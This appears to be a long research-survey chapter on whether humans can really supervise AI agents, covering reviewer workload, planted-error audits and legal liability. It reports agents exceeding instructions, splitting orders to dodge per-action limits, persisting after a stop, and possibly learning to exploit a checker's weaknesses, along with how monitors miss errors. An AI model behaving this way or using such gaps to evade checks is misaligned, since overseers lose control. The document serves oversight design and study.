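If people approve too easily when prompts are frequent, one remedy is to ask them less often and about more important things. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this remedy on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The user's stated goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond those goals, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

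One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and left the rest for the person to decide. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
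| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The standing rules did worst because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The reason for this difference is not clear from Yan's data. Some people had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a certain action, then approved that action when the assistant asked. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

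The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. When a classifier flags actions and a person makes the final decision, many of the unrequested actions the classifier catches still go ahead.

Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. It is harder to explain why 35% of the first group and 74% of those asked in the third let it read private messages. The day was simulated, so nobody's real money or secrets were at risk. Yan also added participants to the third group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar among the randomly assigned participants alone.

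These people did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their test was easier. They read plain descriptions of 18 actions, seven of which were out of bounds, while the testers had to notice one bad command among dozens of technical prompts.

Plans may help people supervise agents more than rules do. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan. But once such an action appeared on the screen, plan-based methods did not improve people's success in correcting it as much. Most of the benefit therefore came before the agent started, when the person could still change what it would do. Participants' comments suggested that they stepped in when they could recognise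 that their judgement was needed, and that having the controls was not enough.

A deployer must also decide how many checks to place during a task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. If the agent asks for confirmation only at the end, one early error can spoil everything after it and force a restart, but confirming every step is tedious. The paper treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem, with the aim of finishing the task in the least time. For the refund agent, this favours a check just after it settles on an amount, before any error carries into the payment, the bookkeeping and the email. However, minimising time does not always minimise harm. The shop can redo a bookkeeping entry but may never recover a payment, so it would want a check before the payment even if that made the average refund slower.

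### Supervision at work

Experiments record how a supervisor answers a prompt, but at work she can decide how much to supervise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the research took place. Most never actively watched an agent while it ran. They put their effort into the instructions and the plan, and then into reviewing the finished code.

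Developers took shortcuts in that review. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. When the agent used a library or programming language they didn't know, they tended to trust it. One developer, who had shipped a feature in a language learned within the previous month, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works". Another read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked.

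Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. *Looks Fine to Me* shows the risk of relying on tests, because every silent defect in its experiment had passed them. The 17 developers were experienced, worked mostly at well-funded companies and gave their agents fairly small tasks, so other supervisors may well check less.

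The volume of work has grown since those interviews. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, staff have built tools that show them what their agents are doing. Anthropic uses AI more heavily than most employers, but employees at any business with the same ratio would have to choose which of their agents' output to read.

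An agent can also steer decisions that its supervisor believes are her own. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), the analysts evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and faced five decisions, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure the crop per hectare or per dollar spent. The experimenters randomly chose which answer the agent would favour and did not tell the analysts.

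The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. If each option was equally likely to be the favourite, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. The 86% rate is consistent with analysts deferring to the agent on 72% of decisions and deciding independently on the rest. Afterwards, about half of those surveyed said the final recommendation reflected their own ideas more than the AI's.

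Neither answer was wrong, so this trial did not test whether people catch errors. It is relevant to Crenshaw's objection to Colorado's presumption of influence, which is that a reviewer may reach the machine's answer independently. In this trial, random assignment rules out independent reasoning as the explanation for most of the agreement, but many of the analysts would sincerely have said that the ideas were theirs. Recruiters who look at a ranked list may behave differently, but their own account of what influenced them would be weak evidence.

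### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people's supervision of agents gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more information than its user can follow and keeps asking for approval, so the user tires and starts taking shortcuts. The user also loses skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned industrial operators would, and newcomers may never acquire it.

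They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on what users approve. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later supervision even harder.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about long sessions, though it compared different people. The developer interviews, from a study Passi co-authored, document the shortcuts. For lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on Bainbridge's analysis of industrial automation and on studies of people who were using AI for a task, such as writing an essay, rather than supervising agents. Programmers do report getting rusty, but self-reports are a poor measure of ability, as the confident participants in *Looks Fine to Me* showed. The feedback loop is a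 conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

Some results point the other way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They did not check more often in the second round, but their checks led them to recognise more of the defects. Participants with more experience of AI agents were no worse at finding defects than those with less. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and an hour or two in a laboratory is weak evidence of how people supervise agents after years on the job.

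The remedy depends on why a supervisor's performance has declined. A tired employee may need only a break, as Mackworth's observers did, but one who has forgotten the returns policy needs retraining or regular practice. To show that supervision itself erodes ability, researchers would have to track the share of errors the same supervisors catch over months and compare it with the share caught by colleagues who still do the work themselves.

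Mitchell and colleagues respond to the suggestion that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while it is still working. This is a good reason to think that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people get worse at it. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but doubt that these will solve the problem, because users seldom study them closely and may trust an agent more just because it offers an explanation.

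Another objection is that better-behaved agents will need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated agents good enough to do without it, and that failures will always be part of acting in a human world. But weaker supervision doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If an agent's error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level while its supervisor's catch rate falls from 40% to 14%, the number of uncaught errors still drops by about 86%. That improvement comes entirely from the agent, and the supervisor's lower catch rate slightly reduces it. A law that lightened the deployer's duties because a person was supervising would reward the deployer for having a supervisor who caught few of the agent's errors.

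## How can real supervision be told from nominal supervision?

A simple calculation can sometimes show that a supervisor has too little time to look at what an AI agent does, and so isn't stopping its errors. If she has enough time, her employer has to test how well she catches them, because her job title and approval rate cannot show this. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, and carmakers use cameras to check that drivers are watching the road.

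### How many agents can one person supervise?

Suppose an agent takes 120 consequential actions an hour and a proper review of each takes 45 seconds. Each hour of the agent's work needs 90 minutes of review, or one and a half full-time reviewers. If a company assigns one employee to ten such agents, she has the work of 15 people. That workload alone is enough to show that most of her supervision is nominal.

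Deployers can avoid this by letting software decide which actions a person sees. If the software escalates only 5% of the agent's actions to a reviewer, she gets six an hour from each agent. They take her four and a half minutes, so she can cover at most 13 agents. In general:

agents per reviewer = 3,600 ÷ (actions per hour × escalation rate × seconds per review)

| Time per review | All actions escalated | 20% escalated | 5% escalated | 1% escalated |
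|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2 | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| 45 seconds | 0.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 67 |
| 3 minutes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 17 |

These numbers are illustrative, but the number of agents the reviewer can cover depends heavily on the assumed review time. If each review takes three minutes, as a proper refund check does, she can cover three agents instead of 13. A manager who wants her to cover 40 can justify that number by assuming that 15 seconds per review is enough.

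Thirteen agents would also leave her almost no spare capacity. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building controls into agents, treats escalations as a queue. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, the average wait for a single reviewer is ρ ÷ (μ − λ), where λ is the number of requests an hour, μ is the number she can review in an hour, and ρ is λ ÷ μ. With ten agents she receives 60 requests an hour and can review 80, so the average wait is just over two minutes. With 13 agents she receives 78, and the average wait rises to 29 minutes.

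The deployer must therefore decide what happens when nobody answers. In the framework's worked example, an agent placing an order of €50,000 or more must wait up to ten minutes for a manager's approval, and the system refuses the order if the manager doesn't answer. If the system approved unanswered orders instead, they would go through unsupervised whenever the manager was busiest. A reviewer with 20 agents would receive 120 requests an hour, and at least a third would expire unread. Staff will soon complain about refused orders, but they may never notice orders that went through without review.

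### Errors that nobody escalates

The 5% figure saves time only because the reviewer never sees the other 95%. Suppose one action in a hundred is harmful. Thirteen agents then produce about 16 harmful actions an hour. If the software escalates half of them to the reviewer and she stops 80% of those, she stops about six and the other ten go ahead. The system as a whole therefore stops 40% of harmful actions, and even a perfect reviewer could raise that only to 50%.

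Escalating more actions helps until the reviewer can't keep up. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions of a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions went through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. Turan built the fatigue into the model, so the simulation can't show where a real reviewer's limit lies. It does distinguish dangerous actions that the software failed to escalate from those that the reviewer failed to catch. Better software would reduce the first kind of error, and a lighter workload would reduce the second.

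### Overload when agents work together

Agents that pass work to one another give reviewers more to check and make each review slower. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the result "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The reasons for one decision may be spread over several agents' logs, so a reviewer has to piece them together before she can judge it. If this raises her time per decision from 45 seconds to three minutes, she can cover a quarter as many agents.

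Reid and colleagues recommend setting each reviewer's maximum workload in advance. If requests exceed it, the deployer would then have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a similar cap, for instance 100 hours of review a week across an institution. The cap applies to hours actually worked, because a limit on the number of cases fails when cases turn out harder than expected. A cap protects reviewers from overload, but it doesn't make them attentive, and the excess work becomes a backlog.

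AI companies already have far more to review than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, and that people review about 50. Reading every flagged transcript would take 31 full-time employees at 45 seconds each, and a transcript usually takes much longer. Software filters and summarises the flags first, so the 50 may be well chosen. But if an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed a person, reviewing them at the usual pace would take almost two years.

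### Planted errors

A planted error is a known fault that an auditor inserts on purpose to see whether a supervisor notices it. Airport software routinely projects a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this practice, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too much. Pistillo and colleagues note that American clinical laboratories face a similar test, in which they must process samples whose results the examiners know but the laboratory staff don't.

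The refund shop could plant a proposal to pay $180 for a $40 kettle, with the payment disabled. If the employee approves it, the shop has direct evidence that they missed an error. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that such misses should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

A flaw planted in the approval queue tests only the employee, while one planted among all the agent's actions also tests whether the software escalates it. In the earlier example, the first test would give a catch rate of 80% and the second 40%. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report results from the second kind of test, as the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. They work at Apollo Research, which has tested automated monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. They found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

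### A worked audit

To tell whether a supervisor catches 80% of errors or only 50%, an auditor has to choose how many errors to plant and how many the supervisor must catch to pass. Factories solved the same problem long ago when deciding how many items to inspect from a batch. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* describes how public health officials borrowed the method in the 1980s. In Bangalore, for example, surveyors visited 19 households with a young child in each area and accepted the area's coverage for a vaccine if at least 16 of the children had received it, according to *Evaluation of Primary Immunization Coverage of Infants Under Universal Immunization Programme*.

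Nineteen also works for this audit, with a pass mark of 13. If the supervisor's true catch rate is H and each plant is an independent trial, the chance that she catches exactly k of them is C(19, k) × H^k × (1 − H)^(19 − k), where C(19, k) is the number of ways to choose k plants out of 19. Adding this up for k from 13 to 19 gives her chance of passing:

| True catch rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
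| 14% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 8% |
| 65% | 48% |
| 80% | 93% |

The audit needs at least 19 plants to have less than a 10% chance of passing a supervisor who catches 50% of them and less than a 10% chance of failing one who catches 80%. It is much less useful for finer distinctions, because telling a 70% catch rate from an 80% one with the same confidence takes more than 100 plants.

An employee who sees 600 proposals a day could receive three planted errors a day and finish the audit in seven working days. If the agent gets one proposal in a thousand wrong, getting the same evidence from real errors would mean rechecking about 19,000 proposals to find 19 errors, which would take 950 hours at three minutes each.

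The result of the calculation depends on how hard the planted defects are to catch. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task. An auditor who planted 19 defects like the easiest would expect reviewers to catch about 14 and pass, but the same reviewers would catch only one or two of 19 defects like the hardest. The planted defects should therefore match the agent's real faults in kind and difficulty, and the agent's own past mistakes are the best source. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses by having people judge old cases with plenty of time, then measuring how many of the same faults reviewers catch under a normal workload.

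Planted cases must also look like ordinary work. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some projected threats look unrealistic because of flaws in the image or an implausible scenario, which could make the system less effective. If every planted refund had a customer number in the wrong format, the employee could score 100% without reading the orders.

Even a realistic audit may overstate how well the reviewer catches errors, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting three errors a day would also raise the share of faulty proposals from 0.1% to 0.6%, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. That is a good reason to keep planting errors permanently, but a result from one week may not hold after the planting stops.

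Finally, nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an agent system with 22 recorded incidents. A retrospective audit would have prevented none of them the first time, but could block 87% from recurring. Planted faults drawn from past incidents probably have much the same limitation.

### Measuring attention

A planted error reveals a lapse in attention only if it appears during the lapse. Cameras in many newer cars try to detect a driver's lapses as they happen by tracking her head and eyes. If she looks away from the road for too long, the car warns her with increasing urgency, and some cars eventually slow down or switch off driver assistance. Some earlier systems sensed only whether the driver was holding the steering wheel, and people fooled them by hanging a weight on it.

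A camera can show that a driver's eyes are on the road, but not that she understands what she sees. The same difficulty arises in an office. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants wear eye-tracking glasses and found no gaze pattern that reliably separated the tasks in which people fixed a defect from those in which they missed it. Heart and breathing measurements didn't reliably separate them either.

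Time on the task did separate them, and a deployer can easily record review times. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing review time with the complexity of the case. Reviews that get shorter while approvals stay the same are a warning sign, as are reviews that take no longer for complicated cases. If the refund employee spends three seconds on a kettle and three seconds on a disputed order of twelve items, she can't be checking the second.

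Short review times are better evidence of nominal supervision than long ones are of real supervision. Nobody can read a page of logs in three seconds, but an employee who knows she is being timed can leave the page open without reading it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Speed can also come from skill. The English mammography experts became faster during a session without finding fewer cancers. When review times fall, an employer can use planted errors to check whether the catch rate has fallen too.

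Activity is an even worse measure. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, probably because they stopped to read and think. Software that rewarded clicks and keystrokes would penalise the participants who fixed the defect. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that all these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

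Override rates, the share of an agent's proposals that a supervisor rejects or changes, are informative mainly as a trend. If the rate falls from 4% to 1% in six months, either the agent has improved or the supervisor has become less willing to object. A fall during each shift that disappears after a break is more suspicious, because the agent's performance is unlikely to follow the supervisor's breaks. A change of staff can also move the rate. Turan had an AI model judge the same 125 actions in three different roles. It considered 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Human reviewers may differ less, but a new supervisor's lower override rate may still reflect a greater tolerance for risk. If an employer sets a target for overrides, staff can meet it by rejecting refunds that the agent was right to propose.

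### Second reviews and interruption tests

In a blind second review, another person decides a sample of cases without seeing the first decision. She should not see the agent's recommendation either, because it could influence her as it influenced the analysts in Anthropic's trial. This method can find kinds of real errors that nobody thought to plant. It also gives an estimate of the agent's error rate, which helps explain a change in overrides.

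Blind review works poorly when errors are rare, because the second reviewer finds too few to estimate anyone's catch rate. Comparing two reviewers' decisions can also mislead, because employees who learned the returns policy from the same faulty manual will make the same mistake, and good reviewers may reasonably disagree about a borderline case.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a slower check, in which companies record the defects later found in AI-generated work, how long they took to find, and whether a person had reviewed the work. A high defect rate in reviewed work suggests weak review, though a low rate may only mean that nobody has looked for defects.

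An interruption test checks whether the supervisor can stop the agent after noticing a problem. The deployer stages a fault, asks her to stop the agent and records when the agent takes its last action. The delay can be long even when people respond quickly. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent that takes 120 actions an hour would have taken another 300 in that time.

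The test should cover any agents that the first agent has started, because Reid and colleagues warn that these may keep running after the first one stops. It should also include a busy day with many alerts, since a drill with a single alert is weak evidence of how the supervisor would perform in an emergency. A good result shows only that the supervisor can stop the agent when told to, so the deployer also needs to plant errors and check whether the supervisor catches them.

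### Where engineers draw the line inside a system

Engineers can reduce the need for human attention by deciding in advance what an agent may do alone. In Claude Code, the user's permission mode sets the general rule, and narrower rules override it. According to Anthropic, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Commands that would delete critical files normally still need a person's approval in that mode, though the user can turn this protection off. An auditor needs to see the complete settings because the name of the mode doesn't show the exceptions.

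Limits fixed in advance work best outside the agent's control. *SARC* ranks the places where a deployer can put them. An instruction in the agent's prompt is the weakest, because the model may not follow it. A limit in the tool is stronger, and one in separate infrastructure, such as the payment network, is the strongest. If the shop's payment system rejected any refund above the price of the returned item, it would stop the $180 payment for the kettle even if the employee had gone home. But such limits stop only errors that somebody can define exactly. The same system would still refund $40 for a kettle that the customer had broken herself.

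Deployers can let software handle the remaining actions that are low-risk and reversible, and have a person review those that are irreversible, unusual or have a large impact, as Reid and colleagues propose. For instance, an agent could draft an email without review, but a person should approve an email to every customer before it is sent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which escalating selected cases detected about 15% more of the real problems than reviewing everything, at the same low rate of false alarms. The book's own system has not yet shown that benefit, because nobody has measured how much time its reviewers spend or which errors they miss.

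An agent can easily get around rules that apply to one action at a time, even by accident. For example, an agent with a limit of €50,000 per order might place two orders of €30,000. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore adds reviews that start when the software coordinating several agents detects an unusual pattern or accumulating costs.

Plan approval moves review earlier, when users seem more willing to object. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for early review. It used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and found that the error typically entered about 18% of the way through. But only 37 of the 95 errors began when the agents were setting the scope of the task or making and revising plans, so a person who approved the first plan could have caught at most 39% of them. Another 34 began as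 the agents carried out an action. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and the agents almost always ignored it. A later check that compared the work with that evidence could have caught many errors that plan approval would miss.

Restoring an earlier state cannot replace either check. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan.

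Automated checks can also return control to a person. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic. This limits how long an agent can keep looking for a way around the check. However, the person takes over a difficult session that she may not have been following, which is the problem Bainbridge described in industrial control rooms. And because only blocks trigger the handover, a harmful action that the classifier labels safe does not return control to her.

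### Is an agent supervised if only another model checks it?

One argument for counting a model's review as real supervision is that supervision exists to prevent harm, and a model may prevent more of it than people do. In one experiment, Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while people stopped 14%. A classifier doesn't get tired, it can examine every action, and developers can test it with far more planted errors than any employee would tolerate. They can also improve it quickly. After Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic faults, Anthropic used the results to strengthen it, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

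One objection is that the two models may share blind spots. An agent and a checker with similar training may misread a policy in the same way, and the checker may be too ready to agree with a fluent explanation. If developers train an agent to satisfy the checker, the agent may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes a system in which people caught about 70% of the incidents by looking at the results as a user would. Automated tests and checks caught almost none of the failures that produced plausible-looking results. This evidence comes from one system with few incidents, but it shows that a checker's high score on dangerous commands could badly mislead a deployer whose agent mostly makes mistakes that look plausible.

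People also tend to miss the same errors as models. In Anthropic's experiment, testers did even worse on the commands the classifier missed than on those it caught. Deployers can measure the overlap by giving the same planted errors to the agent's model, the checker and a person, and counting those that all three miss. A checker from a different developer, or a simple fixed rule, may add more protection than a second copy of a better model.

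The other objection, from Reid and colleagues, is that an AI system cannot be punished or held to account, so adding one does not replace a responsible employee. This is true, but it doesn't make the checker less effective at stopping harm, and the company that chose it can still be held to account for the result.

A supervisor here means a person, so an agent checked only by another model is unsupervised, though it may still be safer than an agent with a nominal supervisor. When a model and a person both check an agent, an auditor should report their catch rates separately, so that a good model doesn't make an inattentive person look effective.

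A person can also supervise the checker. An engineer who sets its rules, plants errors to test it, reads a sample of the actions it allowed and can shut the agent down is doing real work that may prevent a great deal of harm. But if she did not review a particular refund the agent issued, that refund would count as automated under a law that requires a person to be involved in each decision.

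## Who is liable on each side of the line?

An AI agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so when one causes harm, a court or regulator has to decide which person or company is responsible. The obvious candidate is whoever was supervising the agent, if anyone was. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act settles this in advance for self-driving cars. No comparable statute covers AI agents, so courts will mostly apply the ordinary law of negligence and product liability, under which several people and companies can share responsibility.

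### Immunity in the driving seat

Under Part 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is the person in position to take control while an authorised self-driving feature drives the car. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so she cannot be convicted if it runs a red light while she reads her email. The immunity also covers what follows from the car's mistake. If the car pulls out in front of a lorry and she grabs the wheel just before the collision, she commits no offence as long as she then drives as well as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver.

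The Act removes her immunity in four situations:

- She has not taken over by the end of the period that a transition demand allows. She keeps her immunity even then if the offence results from the car's own breach of certain handover requirements.
- The car has stopped somewhere illegal and she chooses to walk away from it.
- The car enters a toll road or charging zone and nobody pays.
- She has tampered with the car so that the feature runs where it isn't authorised, or she knows that someone else has.

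A user-in-charge's immunity doesn't cover her condition or qualifications, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed. She also has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. In a dispute over whether the car asked her to take over, her defence may depend on records that the manufacturer's equipment created.

Under Part 1 of the Act, the regulator can fine the company behind the feature (the authorised self-driving entity), restrict the authorisation or order the company to correct the problem. The company isn't prosecuted for the red light as a driver would be. An injured pedestrian can claim compensation separately under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the car's insurer pay first and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. The pedestrian therefore doesn't have to work out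 whether the software or the person in the seat was at fault.

No one can use the immunity until the government can authorise vehicles. A similar rule for the refund shop would protect the employee from blame for the agent's payments, unless she had ignored a request to take over or switched off the agent's spending limit.

### The moral crumple zone

On the supervised side, the human supervisor often gets more blame than her control over events justifies. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators'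 errors than on the automated systems that had confused them.

The related term "liability sponge" refers to a person whose main function in practice is to absorb legal responsibility. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that lawmakers create liability sponges when they require people to do supervisory tasks that nobody can do reliably. His example is social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override a prediction and a tragedy follows, and for the bias if they follow a biased prediction.

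Companies can create the same problem by following the now common management advice to give every agent a named human owner. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a September survey in which 72% of a panel of AI experts agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One panellist, Amit Shah, warned that companies could blame the machine, which he called "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles points out that a company can also blame an employee who approved an agent she did not design and could not fully inspect.

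A named owner is useful if she can change the agent's permissions or refuse to deploy it. Without those powers, she becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she did not control. SmarterArticles describes a Harvard proposal to classify agents the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that whoever actually controls an agent is liable for it.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car testing self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if the software failed. The software did not classify Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Vasquez was looking down while her phone streamed a television show.

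The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its test drivers ineffectively and failing to deal with automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two to one, and it had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving.

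Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Htin concludes that Vasquez became a liability sponge who absolved the failures of the design. That is right about the criminal law, which punished only her, but less accurate otherwise, since Uber paid the settlement and federal investigators criticised it in detail. Vasquez also shared responsibility for what happened, because her job was to watch and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But Uber had good reason to expect lapses from a person alone at night in a car that mostly drove itself, and it could have kept the second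 employee or the emergency brakes.

The British immunity would not have helped her. A test car that needs somebody to watch it is on the supervised side of the line, so she would have remained the driver.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida case shows that a manufacturer can also be liable for an accident on the supervised side. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance feature, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

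Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. The award made Tesla liable for $200 million in punitive damages and about $43 million in compensation, the latter figure according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng) in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026).

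The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. For Tesla's $43 million, that limit would be about $129 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court had failed to apply a Florida cap.

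The jury held the supervising driver mostly responsible, but Tesla still faced a bill of $243 million. More than four-fifths of that sum is punishment for Tesla's own conduct and isn't based on its 33% share of the fault. This division of fault doesn't bind other juries, and the appeal could change the result. Still, a company whose defence is that "the driver must watch the road" has reason to worry about how it encouraged drivers to behave.

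If McGee had been the user-in-charge of an authorised car under the British Act, he would not have been criminally liable for how it drove through the junction. The Florida jury had to decide how much a distracted man should have noticed, a judgment the Law Commissions wanted to avoid.

### Who could be negligent when an agent causes harm?

A person or company is negligent if it has a duty to take reasonable care, fails to take it and so causes harm. When a business's AI agent harms somebody, a claimant could accuse the supervisor, the deployer or the developer of negligence.

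A court would compare the supervisor with a reasonable person in her position. If her approval box showed only an amount, even a careful employee might have clicked yes. If she had the order, the time and the training but opened no links in six months, she would be harder to defend. Claimants seldom gain much by suing her personally, because an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work and has more money. She is more at risk of dismissal, professional discipline or, as in Tempe, prosecution.

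The rule that employers are liable for an employee's wrongdoing, even if they weren't careless themselves, works less well for AI agents, because software isn't an employee and can't be negligent. Software also doesn't fit the law of agency, under which one person authorises another to act for them. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the standard American definition, which requires both to be persons who consent to the relationship. The paper recommends using agency law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, such as agents that exceed their authority, instead of applying it to software directly. So a customer harmed by an AI agent may have to prove that the company itself was careless, whereas the company would automatically be liable for the same mistake by a careless clerk.

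Courts have not been sympathetic to companies that try to exploit this. In 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal ruled on a claim by an Air Canada passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about fares. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The decision does not bind other courts, but few judges are likely to find the airline's argument persuasive.

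Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer may be liable even if nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent did, because the law generally requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. After enough public reports of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, a deployer ought to know that its own might do so, and the agent's unpredictability becomes part of the risk. This argument is persuasive for an agent with access to payments or customer records, but weaker when an agent with narrow permissions causes a kind of harm nobody has seen before.

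The developer could be negligent in how it built or tested the agent, or in making the agent hard to supervise. Htin proposes that courts presume a developer negligent when its system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer shows that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. He relies on the "cheapest cost avoider" principle, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, which places liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A developer can build a readable log once, whereas thousands of deployers would each have to decipher an unreadable one. Under the same principle, the deployer would be liable when the problem comes from its own setup, as when a shop gives an agent access to a database it doesn't need.

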